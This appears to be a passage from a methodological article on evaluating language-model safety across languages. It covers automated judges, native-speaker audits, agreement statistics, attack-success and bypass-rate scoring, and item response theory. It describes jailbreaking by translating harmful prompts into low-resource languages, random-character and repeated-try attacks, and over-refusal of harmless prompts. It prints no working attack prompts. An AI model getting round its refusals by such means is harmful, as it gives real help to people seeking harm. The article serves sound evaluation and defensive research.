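The harmless prompts give a clearer measure of understanding, because a model has no safety reason to deflect them. GPT-4o deflected 13% of them in English, 39% in Amharic and 40% in Yoruba. On the translated harmful prompts, it deflected 9% in Amharic and 16% in Yoruba. A model can refuse a harmful prompt after recognising one alarming word, without understanding the rest, so some refusals may also hide misunderstanding.

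The refusal rates for harmless prompts are harder to believe. GPT-5.2 supposedly refused 72% of them in English. These prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so some refusals are likely, but the judge's instructions may have inflated the number. Akinode and colleagues published only one set of instructions, which describes every request as harmful and has no label for a helpful answer to a harmless request. If they also used it for the harmless prompts, the judge, GPT-4.1, may have mislabelled many ordinary answers.

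### Failed answers in models that use tools

TukaBench infers misunderstanding from what a model writes. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) also tested understanding separately. It gave models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. A model could refuse at once, or use a tool to fetch the page and then either help or refuse.

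The study covers ten models and seven languages, but its clearest evidence on failed answers comes from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Nawal and colleagues compared English requests with the same requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, keeping the page in English. Among answers that the models gave after fetching the page, 64.3% were harmful in English, compared with an average of 52.7% in the other four languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, so the models hadn't become more cautious, but failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

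In a separate test without tools, Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise each request in English. The small models identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but at most 48.4% in any of the four lower-resource languages. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers to requests the models understood was about the same in English (67.9%) and the other languages (71.0%). For requests they didn't understand, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages.

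These rates also leave out requests for which the model never fetched the page. The small models fetched it for 62% of the English requests and 92% of the requests in the four other languages. As a result, the share of all requests that ended in a harmful answer rose in Swahili and Haitian Creole, even though the answers were less often harmful.

The four closed models in the study, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, understood the lower-resource languages better. After fetching the page, they gave harmful answers 46.5% of the time in English and 60.7% in those languages. The contrast with the small models fits the idea that poor understanding can hide weak refusals. However, an automated judge sorted the failures from the refusals, and no human checked those labels. Native speakers checked the harmfulness labels only in English, Chinese and Hindi.

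### Judging the original or a translation

An automated judge can read an answer in its original language or in an English translation. A judge that reads Igbo badly may mislabel the original, but translation can change the answer and even make nonsense look like a real one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) includes a Telugu answer that annotators found incomprehensible, next to an estimated English translation that reads fairly smoothly.

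Atil and colleagues judged answers in the original language rather than in translation because this was more accurate in their preliminary tests, though they give no figures. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares both methods on a different task, scoring how far models support restricting people's rights. The two methods gave similar results in high- and medium-resource languages, but in Zulu, judging the translation shifted the average score toward support for restrictions and produced more extreme scores.

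Nawal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for answers in lower-resource languages before and after the answers were translated into English. The labels matched for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers, depending on the language and experiment. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the original answers, its labels matched GPT-4o's for 72.7% to 86.4% of them. Translating an answer can therefore change its label about as often as switching to another company's judge. These comparisons measure only agreement, so they can't establish which labels were right.

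Language affects judges' decisions even when translation preserves the meaning. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, asked four judges to choose the better answer in each of 419 pairs. Translating the pairs into Chinese, or a mixture of Chinese and English, changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their choices. All four judges were most accurate in English. The study tested judgements of quality rather than safety. Chinese is also a high-resource language, so the effect could be larger in Yoruba.

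Judging answers in their original language seems the better default, as long as the judge also sees the English version of the prompt. The tester can also have the judge label a translation of each answer and ask a native speaker to check the answers whose two labels differ.

### Writing the rubric

The rubric is the set of instructions that defines the labels. Many disagreements between judges and people come from answers that a rubric doesn't clearly cover. Vij and colleagues ran a joint test for government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. They gave two open models prompts in ten languages, and staff from the participating bodies then reviewed the judge's labels. Staff and the judge disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning.

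Refusals can also be unclear. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided blunt refusals, which the annotators put down to politeness. In Cantonese, the models sometimes just described a legal alternative, or told the user not to do what they had asked about. By TukaBench's definitions, a judge could label these answers either refused or deflected. If it labels them deflected, a polite refusal in Japanese will look like a failure to understand.

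Vague answers are also hard to label. In one experiment, Nawal and colleagues asked the small models to answer in Igbo or Swahili, and classified 79.2% of the non-harmful answers as failures or as excuses about the language. When they stopped counting generic answers as failures, because the model may have been vague on purpose, the figure fell to 62.5%.

A rubric should therefore say how to label at least these answers:

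- a warning followed by harmful instructions
- a safe alternative without an explicit refusal
- encouragement to do harm without any practical steps
- a partial answer, or one that stops in the middle
- an answer in the wrong language
- nonsense that contains alarming words

Several yes/no questions may work better than one choice among three labels. A judge could decide whether the answer addresses the request, whether it declines and whether it gives usable help, and simple rules could turn those decisions into a label. An answer that declines but still gives usable help would count as harmful, which would handle most of the misleading warnings. Vij and colleagues added an "N.A." label for edge cases during their exercise and recommend separate labels for nonsense, off-topic answers and mixed-language output.

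### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to check a judge is to count how often it gives the same label as a person. This raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others.

Suppose a native speaker and an automated judge label the same 100 answers. Each marks 10 as harmful, but they have only two of these in common. The speaker alone marks eight, the judge alone marks another eight, and neither marks the remaining 82. Raw agreement is high, at 84%, even though the judge misses eight of the 10 answers the speaker marked harmful.

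Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters each marked 10% of answers as harmful at random, they would both say "harmful" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both say "not harmful" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. If each rater had marked half of the answers as harmful, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

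Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of labellers. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used it to compare six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 questions asking for advice or decisions on matters such as credit and hiring, and 56 about violence and other obvious harms. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the questions and answers into five other languages. Each judge then answered six yes/no questions about every answer, including whether it was a refusal and whether it was safe.

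| Question for the judges | English: raw agreement | English: alpha | Telugu: raw agreement | Telugu: alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice: is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 99.2% | 0.05 |
| Advice: is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 77.7% | −0.04 |
| Obvious harms: is it a refusal? | 95.5% | 0.90 | 96.2% | 0.92 |
| Obvious harms: is it safe? | 92.0% | 0.60 | 90.3% | 0.42 |

For obvious harms, the judges identified refusals consistently but agreed less on whether answers were safe. This is a reason to base labels on visible features of an answer where possible. For advice, the judges shared no standard of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while other judges usually accepted it.

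Alpha for refusals in Telugu was only 0.05, despite 99.2% raw agreement. GPT-4o-mini almost never refused to give advice, so a few disagreements were enough to bring alpha close to zero. With so few refusals in the sample, the low alpha doesn't prove that the judges are bad at recognising them in Telugu. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both alpha and raw agreement for this reason.

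Agreement between the judges also doesn't show that they are accurate, since all six could make the same mistake. And their task was fairly easy, because the Telugu answers were translations of fluent English. In a real test, they have to read Telugu that the model wrote itself, which may be less fluent.

### How well judges match native speakers

Akinode and colleagues checked their judge on answers that models had written in the African languages themselves. The sample had 1,500 answers, covering 50 prompts, five models and six languages. Three native speakers labelled each answer independently, and the majority label became the reference. Akinode and colleagues left out 85 answers when measuring agreement because all three speakers had chosen different labels. They later tried two other judges on the same answers.

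| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Three-way ties out of 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 10 |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | 8 |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | 14 |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | 13 |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | 4 |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | 36 |

These are raw agreement rates. Akinode and colleagues don't report kappa, which would have been low for Amharic. The native speakers labelled so many Amharic answers deflected that a judge giving every answer that label would have matched them at least 57% of the time, as often as GPT-4.1 did. Akinode and colleagues suggest that Amharic's script is the main reason for the poor agreement, since the language has about as many resources as Hausa.

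The errors also seem to be mostly in one direction. The next table compares GPT-4.1's labels for the full test with the native speakers' labels for the 50 prompts, both averaged over the same six languages.

| Model | Refused, judge | Refused, native speakers | Harmful, judge | Harmful, native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 21.7% | 23.5% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 52.3% | 9.3% | 25.7% |
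| Grok 3 | 45.8% | 23.0% | 31.5% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 78.7% | 52.7% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 61.1% | 25.0% | 18.5% | 30.3% |

The comparison is rough, because the 50 prompts may have been harder than average. But the judge labelled at most 29% of GPT-4o's answers harmful on any of the three prompt sets, and at most 13% of GPT-5.2's. GPT-4.1 therefore probably labelled as refusals many answers that native speakers considered harmful or deflected. Tang and colleagues' judge seems to have made a similar mistake with Llama 3's answers in Sinhala.

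This weakens TukaBench's main finding, that African-language prompts raise deflections much more than harmful answers. If the native speakers are right, the headline rates far understate how often the models gave harmful answers in these languages. Nobody checked the English labels in the same way, so we can't tell how much larger the gap with English would be.

Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up rather than the judge. The native speakers saw the original English prompt and three worked examples of each label, while GPT-4.1 received only the translated prompt, the answer and a one-line definition of each label. It might have done better with the same information.

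Other checks have found closer agreement. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that people agreed with more than 87% of a judge's labels in African languages. TukaBench's speakers chose their own labels, but AfriGuard's reviewers seem to have seen the judge's labels and decided whether they agreed, which tends to raise agreement. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, GPT-4o's labels had an average kappa of 0.64 with human labels.

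A language's resource level doesn't always predict how accurately an automated judge will label answers in it. In the joint government test, human annotators and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, but on no more than 5% in Swahili or Malay. Each participating body supplied its own annotators, usually only a few per language, so stricter reviewers may explain the Japanese figure. Vij and colleagues recommend blind checks and a more varied group of annotators.

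Mistakes by a judge matter even more when a test gives the attacker several tries. Akinode and colleagues also ran an automated attack that adds random characters to a prompt, then retries with fewer of them until the judge labels an answer harmful, for up to seven tries in all. GPT-5.2's average rate on the translated prompts rose from 2.6% to 22%. Much of that increase may be real, but if a judge wrongly labels 3% of answers harmful, and its mistakes are independent, seven tries will produce at least one false success for 19% of prompts.

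Many researchers skip checking automated judges against human labels in the languages where it is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings…* (2026) reviews 33 computational linguistics papers that used automated judges. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Of the eight papers with no direct check, three involved low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Fifteen papers relied on judges from a single model family. Four of the 33 were about safety or toxic language, and only one of those included a comparison with reference labels.

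### Auditing a judge with native speakers

A native-speaker audit can estimate how often the judge is wrong in each language, and in which direction. It doesn't have to be expensive. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.20 per label, so having three people label each of 250 answers cost $150 per language.

1. **Decide how many answers to check.** If the judge is right about 80% of the time, a random sample of 50 answers measures its accuracy to within about 11 percentage points either way, 100 answers to within 8, and 250 to within 5. At least 100 per language is a sensible minimum, and 250 is better if the languages are close together. The answers should come from many different prompts, because a judge may repeat the same mistake on every answer to one prompt.

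2. **Sample by language and by the judge's label.** If a judge labels only 4% of the answers in a language harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about four of them. It is better to draw separately from the answers labelled refused, harmful and deflected, with at least 50 from each. The largest group deserves extra checks, because a small error rate there can affect many answers. The sample should also include every model in the test.

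3. **Prepare the annotators.** Three native speakers per language allow a majority vote. They shouldn't be the people who translated the prompts, and they should know the variety of the language that the test uses. They need to see the English prompt, the translated prompt and the full answer, but not the judge's label or the name of the model. They can first label about 20 practice answers and discuss any differences, so that the tester can clarify the rubric before the real audit. They should also know in advance what kind of material they will read, and be free to stop.

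4. **Compare the labels.** The tester should first measure how well the speakers agree with each other, then how well the judge agrees with their majority label. Both results need raw agreement and kappa for each language separately, since a pooled figure could hide a failure in Amharic behind a success in Swahili. A table of the judge's labels against the speakers' labels will show which mistakes are common. Three-way ties are worth reporting as a result in themselves.

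Because the sample contains equal numbers of common and rare labels, the tester has to weight the results by how often the judge used each label before estimating an overall rate. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 Yoruba answers and marks 600 refused, 100 harmful and 300 deflected. The speakers check 50 from each group and find that 10% of the answers marked refused, 80% of those marked harmful and 20% of those marked deflected are harmful. The estimated number of harmful answers is 60 + 80 + 60 = 200. The true rate is about 20%, twice the judge's figure, even though most of its "harmful" labels were correct.

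The remedy for low agreement depends on who disagrees. If the speakers often disagree with each other, the rubric may be unclear, or the answers may be so garbled that no label fits, as probably happened with some of the Amharic answers in TukaBench. Changing the judge won't help in either case. The tester should discuss examples with the speakers, rewrite the rubric and have them label a new sample.

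If the speakers agree with each other but not with the judge, the tester can use the judge's most common mistakes to decide what to change. A judge that labels harmful answers safe because they open with a warning needs an instruction and an example about warnings. One that misreads the language may do better with the English prompt, a translation of the answer or a different model. No single model is best for every language. Among the models compared in TukaBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the speakers most often in Swahili but least often in the other five languages. The tester should check any revised judge on new answers, because a change that fixes the mistakes in one sample may not work on another.

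Using two judges from different companies can also help. Government testers did this in a later joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Native speakers can then focus on the answers the judges label differently, but they should still check some that the judges label the same, in case both are wrong.

No kappa value guarantees that a judge is good enough. A judge that misses one harmful answer in ten can still show that a rate of 50% is higher than one of 5%, but it can't reliably rank two languages whose rates are 3 points apart. If the likely error remains larger than the difference the tester wants to measure, native speakers should label all the answers in that language, or a random sample large enough to estimate the rate without the judge. If the tester can't afford either, they should publish the audit results and leave that language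 out of the ranking.

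## Turning labels into scores

Once every answer has a label, the tester has to decide which answers to count and what to divide by. These choices can turn the same labels into very different scores. Take an invented model that receives 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in another language, X:

| Label | English | Language X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 90 | 50 |
| Deflected | 0 | 20 |
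| Harmful | 10 | 30 |

Because each prompt appears in both languages, the tester can also compare the model's two answers to each prompt. In English, the model refused 24 of the 30 prompts that got harmful answers in X and gave harmful answers to the other 6.

### Five scores from one set of answers

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% | How often does a harmful request in X get real help? |
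| Difference from English | 30% − 10% | 20 points | How much more often does it get help in X than in English? |
| Bypass rate | 24 ÷ 90 | 26.7% | If the model refuses in English, how often does translating the prompt into X work? |
| Harmful share without deflections | 30 ÷ (30 + 50) | 37.5% | When the model either helps or refuses, how often does it help? |
| Non-refusal rate | (30 + 20) ÷ 100 | 50% | How often does the model fail to refuse? |

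For people who speak X, the attack success rate is usually the best summary, because it covers every prompt and counts only responses that actually help. The bypass rate fits the case of an attacker who writes in English and translates a prompt only after the model refuses it. The non-refusal rate is the weakest guide to harm, since two fifths of the non-refusals here are deflections.

The net difference from English is 20 more harmful answers. Translation into X turned 24 refusals into harmful answers, but 4 prompts that got harmful answers in English no longer did.

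Researchers don't use these names consistently. Shen and colleagues called the share without deflections the harmful rate. *Multilingual Blending* (2024) reports a "bypass rate" of 0% for GPT-4o in English, where the term means attack success. Under the definition in the table, English has no bypass rate, because the calculation starts from prompts that the model handled safely in English.

None of the five scores covers harmless prompts, which need a separate score. Al Sahili and colleagues found that one of their two models refused too few harmful prompts outside English while the other refused too many harmless ones, a difference that a pooled score would hide.

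### Leaving out prompts the model misunderstood

Dropping deflections to separate a model's safety from its language skills also changes which prompts the score covers. Suppose that in a third language, Y, the model deflects 80 prompts, refuses 10 and gives harmful answers to 10. Its attack success rate is 10%, the same as in English. Without deflections, its harmful share is 50%, which makes Y look worse than X. The 20 prompts it didn't deflect are probably the plainest ones, so 50% is a poor estimate of how often it would answer the other 80 harmfully if it knew Y better.

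In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when testing partly translated prompts. They split each harmful request into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful task itself. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each request. Any remaining words stayed in English. They then compared models' refusal rates when only the instruction was translated with the rates when only the harmful task was translated.

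Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 5 percentage points less often when the harmful task was the translated part, in both Chinese and Spanish. DeepSeek showed a similar difference in Spanish and almost none in Chinese. The largest difference was 13.7 points, for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the prompts in every version. The harmful task was usually longer than the instruction, so the amount of translated text may explain some of these differences.

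A model may refuse mixed prompts less often because it doesn't understand them. Zhou and colleagues therefore had Gemini identify the instruction and the task in each prompt, and it got both right 70.4% of the time. When they kept only the requests for which Gemini identified instruction and task correctly in both compared versions, the Spanish difference fell from 5.3 to 4.6 points and the Chinese difference rose from 5.3 to 6.0.

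They treat these results as a side check, not as better estimates. Translation affects whether the model understands a prompt, so it partly determines which prompts the restriction keeps. This is like judging a drug only on the patients who kept taking it. The restriction also shrank the Spanish comparison from 188 requests to 130.

Their main results also have a selection problem. They sampled 300 harmful requests but kept only the 190 that three annotating models split consistently and that passed automatic checks in all nine versions. None of the 45 copyright requests survived, and only 3 of the 20 chemical and biological ones did, mostly because the checking model returned no verdict on them. The findings therefore cover very little of the most dangerous material.

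A tester who wants to allow for misunderstanding can still calculate the restricted score, but should publish it with the attack success rate for all prompts and the share of prompts the model deflected. The English comparison must also use the same restricted set of prompts.

### Bypass rates across 79 languages

The bypass rate also leaves out some prompts, those that got harmful answers in English. It is the share of the remaining prompts that get unsafe answers when translated. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, used it to compare ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The models' mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

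The order of the models is much less certain than the range. Migone calculated the bypass rate under three ways of conditioning on safe English answers, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between methods, although their answers stayed the same.

An invented comparison shows how this can happen. Model A is the one from the worked example, and model B refuses far fewer prompts in English:

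| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts refused in English | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful answers in X to those prompts | 24 (26.7%) | 15 (25%) |
| Harmful answers in X to the 60 prompts both refused | 9 (15%) | 15 (25%) |

If the tester scores each model only on the prompts it refused in English, model B looks slightly safer than model A. On the 60 prompts that both models refused in English, A is clearly safer. Most of A's failures came from 30 difficult prompts that B had answered harmfully even in English, so B's score left them out. Scoring every model on the prompts they all refused in English fixes this, but that set can shrink whenever the tester adds a model.

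Migone also found that unsafe answers were concentrated in certain language families, largely the same ones for every model. Translation software may be part of the reason, because it sometimes produces degenerate text, such as a phrase repeated over and over or a string of words with no clear meaning. If it did this more often in some families, every model would receive the same bad prompts and could give unsafe answers in the same languages.

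Degenerate translations are a weaker explanation for the differences between models. Migone found that each family affected some models more than others, and that these differences remained significant after every control for translation quality and other factors.

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual data for training AI and stands to gain if developers believe their models are unsafe in smaller languages. The company's blog post *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study. That version covers about 210,000 answers, or roughly 266 for each model in each language. Commercial software translated the prompts, and people checked samples. An automated judge labelled every answer safe or unsafe, so deflections had to count as one or the other. The post reports high agreement between the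 judge and human experts but gives no figure.

The blog post presents translation as a reliable jailbreak and doesn't mention the unstable ranking or the degenerate translations. To its credit, the later paper reports both, although neither helps to sell data.

The company's figures also show how much the form of a score matters. Its press release highlights a four- to fivefold increase in harmful answers, using the example of hate and discrimination, where the rate rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages. The ratio is large partly because the English rate is so low. Averaged over all topics, the most affected models got worse by 20 to 25 points.

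A small difference from English can be misleading too. In the blog post, one group of models had an unsafe rate that rose by less than 6 points outside English, because it was already high in English.

The post reports that Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages had "60–90% higher unsafe odds" than low-resource Indo-European ones. Odds are the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones, so they grow faster than the rate of unsafe answers. If that rate were 30%, odds 60% to 90% higher would raise it to between 41% and 45%.

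### Counting success in any language

Some testers count a prompt as a success if it works in at least one of several languages. If three languages each have a 30% attack success rate and the results are independent, the chance that a prompt fails in all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%. The combined rate is therefore 65.7%, more than twice the rate in any one language.

Real results are seldom independent across languages, because a prompt that works in one is more likely to work in another. If the same 30 of 100 prompts worked in all three languages, the combined rate would stay at 30%. Yong and colleagues' 79% is the share of prompts that worked in at least one of four languages, though *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports it only as a rise from under 1%.

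Repeated tries in one language have the same effect. If a prompt works with probability p and the attacker makes K independent tries, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a comparison can be distorted when one method gets more tries than another. It examines a 2023 study in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 and a rival had 31%. The first method collected 392 answers per prompt and kept the one most likely to be harmful, while the second got a single answer. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

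They then gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a set of 160 prompts without any jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was harmful. In the study that had supplied the prompts, the same model gave harmful answers to 31% of them on a single try, and the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so their numbers aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

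Likewise, an attacker who tries three languages should be compared with one who makes three attempts in English. If each English attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 27.1% of the time. The 65.7% success rate across three languages should therefore be compared with 27.1%, not 10%. At its least random setting, a model tends to repeat itself, so the tester would have to reword the English prompt for each attempt.

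### Sampling error

Small tests give imprecise scores. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 8 of 46 prompts. Its attack success rate is 17.4%, the same as DeepSeek's rate in Zulu in the test by Marx and Dunaiski, but another 46 prompts of the same kind might easily have produced 5 or 12 harmful answers. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. Zhou and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when counts are small:

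interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 out of 46, a rate of 17.4%, the interval is about 9% to 31%. A model with that rate could therefore be anything from fairly safe to worse than the invented model in language X. That model gave 30 harmful answers to 100 prompts, so its interval is 22% to 40%.

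Pairing the prompts helps when comparing languages, because only prompts whose outcome changed carry information about the difference. In the worked example, 24 prompts drew harmful responses only in X, and 4 did so only in English. If translation made no difference, these 28 changes would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2 of 10,000 tests. The difference from English is clearly real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points.

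Testing many languages produces false alarms. Ten models in 78 languages make 780 comparisons with English, and at the usual 5% threshold about 39 would look significant even if language had no effect. Testers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests. Zhou and colleagues found differences of about 5 points for Gemini and DeepSeek. Three of these passed the 5% threshold individually, but none did after a correction for the six planned tests.

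Repeated answers to the same prompt add less information than answers to new prompts. Running each of 24 prompts ten times yields 240 answers, but if those 24 prompts are unusually easy to refuse, all 240 answers will be biased toward refusal.

### Judge errors that differ between languages

Confidence intervals allow for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for mistakes by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how those mistakes affect a score:

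measured rate = c × r + f × (1 − r)

In this formula, r is the true rate of harmful answers, c is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose the judge in the worked example catches 95% of harmful answers in English but only 70% in X, and wrongly flags 5% of other answers in both languages.

- In English, the measured rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%.
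- In X, it is 0.70 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 24.5%.

The measured difference is 10.5 points, about half the true 20. If a native-speaker audit has estimated c and f for each language, the tester can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

For X, this gives (24.5 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5) = 30%, as it should. With real data, any uncertainty in the audit also makes the corrected rate less certain.

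A judge that is equally accurate in two languages can still produce scores that aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Their example compares systems, but the arithmetic is the same for languages.

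Switching judges sometimes changes the rates more than the differences between them. When Zhou and colleagues switched judges in a pilot with English and Chinese, the share of Gemini's answers labelled unsafe rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the effect of translating the harmful task only fell from 11.5 to 9.9 points. This is reassuring for English and Chinese, which most judges handle well. In Amharic or Igbo, where judges' labels often differ from those of native speakers, a tester can't assume that the errors will cancel out.

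Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing, which rules out comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-392 rate. The second, measurement validity, requires that the test measure those quantities accurately. A test can fail the second condition because of its prompts as well as its judge. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten supposedly prohibited political prompts in one jailbreak study clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade.

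### Comparing attack with no attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses another paired score, the resilience gap. MLCommons is a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems. The benchmark gives eight open models 264 harmful prompts, first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The same judge labels both sets of answers.

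resilience gap = safe answers to plain prompts − safe answers under attack

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. This gap doesn't measure differences between languages, so it can't be compared with a difference from English.

A tester can calculate a resilience gap in each language to see whether an attack reduces a model's resilience more in some languages than in others. By this measure, the jailbreak text that Deng and colleagues attached to their prompts reduced resilience more in other languages than in English for GPT-4, but not for ChatGPT.

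Three of the larger models in the MLCommons test had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may have recognised the jailbreak, failed to understand the reworked prompt, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't decode. The same explanations are possible when a model seems safer in a low-resource language than in English. The benchmark's final labels, violating and non-violating, don't show which explanation is correct.

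The largest gap for any type of harm is 15.11 points, for violent crime, but its starting rate of 1.56% represents only three unsafe answers out of 192 plain ones. Each type has 24 prompts, and all eight models answered each prompt.

The judge's published error rates are hard to reconcile with the results. Against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even a perfectly safe one, yet it reported 11.08% and 18.65%. Unless the 37.9% has a different denominator from the one stated, the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark itself. The human-labelled answers came from only 15 prompts, all reworked by jailbreaks, and may have been unusually hard to judge. Error rates can be used to correct a score only if they were measured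 on a representative sample of the answers it covers.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies don't define their success rate clearly, and that readers often can't correct a bad comparison without detailed records. For a multilingual test, the most useful record is a table with one row per prompt, showing the label for each language, model and try. Testers can publish this table without releasing the prompts or the harmful answers. Readers could then calculate any of the five scores, or fit the item response models that Zhang and colleagues use to separate the causes combined in a single success rate.

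## Separating the effects of model, prompt and language

A harmful answer to a Swahili prompt can have several causes. The model may be unsafe in every language, the request may be one that many models answer, or models in general may be less safe in Swahili. The cause may also be specific to this prompt in Swahili, such as a bad translation. An attack success rate does not distinguish between these causes. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure them separately with item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for exams and psychological tests.

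### Item response theory in a school test

Suppose two pupils each answer 15 out of 20 questions correctly, but one of them sat a harder paper. Their scores are equal although their abilities probably aren't. Item response theory gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and estimates them together from everyone's right and wrong answers. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

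P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the pupil's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

Some questions separate strong pupils from weak ones more sharply than others. A fuller version of the model therefore multiplies the difference by the question's discrimination, α. With α = 2, the same two pupils would have chances of 88% and 12%.

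If pupils who take a test in translation do much worse on one question than equally able pupils who take the original, the translation has probably made that question harder. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in jailbreak tests, treating models as the pupils, prompts as the questions and safe answers as correct ones.

### The formula for safe answers

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

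The table defines each symbol and gives an invented example, except that 0.92 is the average θ in the study.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in English | Value in another language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 | 1 |
| θ | The model's general safety | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| δ | How much safer the model is in this language than θ suggests (negative if less safe) | 0 | −0.1 |
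| β | How hard it is to answer the prompt safely in English | −2 | −2 |
| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general | 0 | 0.2 |
| τ | The cross-lingual safety gap, or extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0.6 |

In English, the difference is 0.92 − (−2) = 2.92, and σ(2.92) is about 0.95. In the other language, it is (0.92 − 0.1) − (−2 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 2.02, and σ(2.02) is about 0.88. The chance of a harmful answer therefore rises from 5% to 12%. Without τ, the gap specific to this prompt in this language, it would have risen only to 7%, so τ accounts for most of the increase.

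Because δ is zero in English by definition, θ is a model's safety in English, although Zhang and colleagues call it language-agnostic. A model that is unusually unsafe in English will get a low θ even if it does well in every other language.

### Anchor prompts

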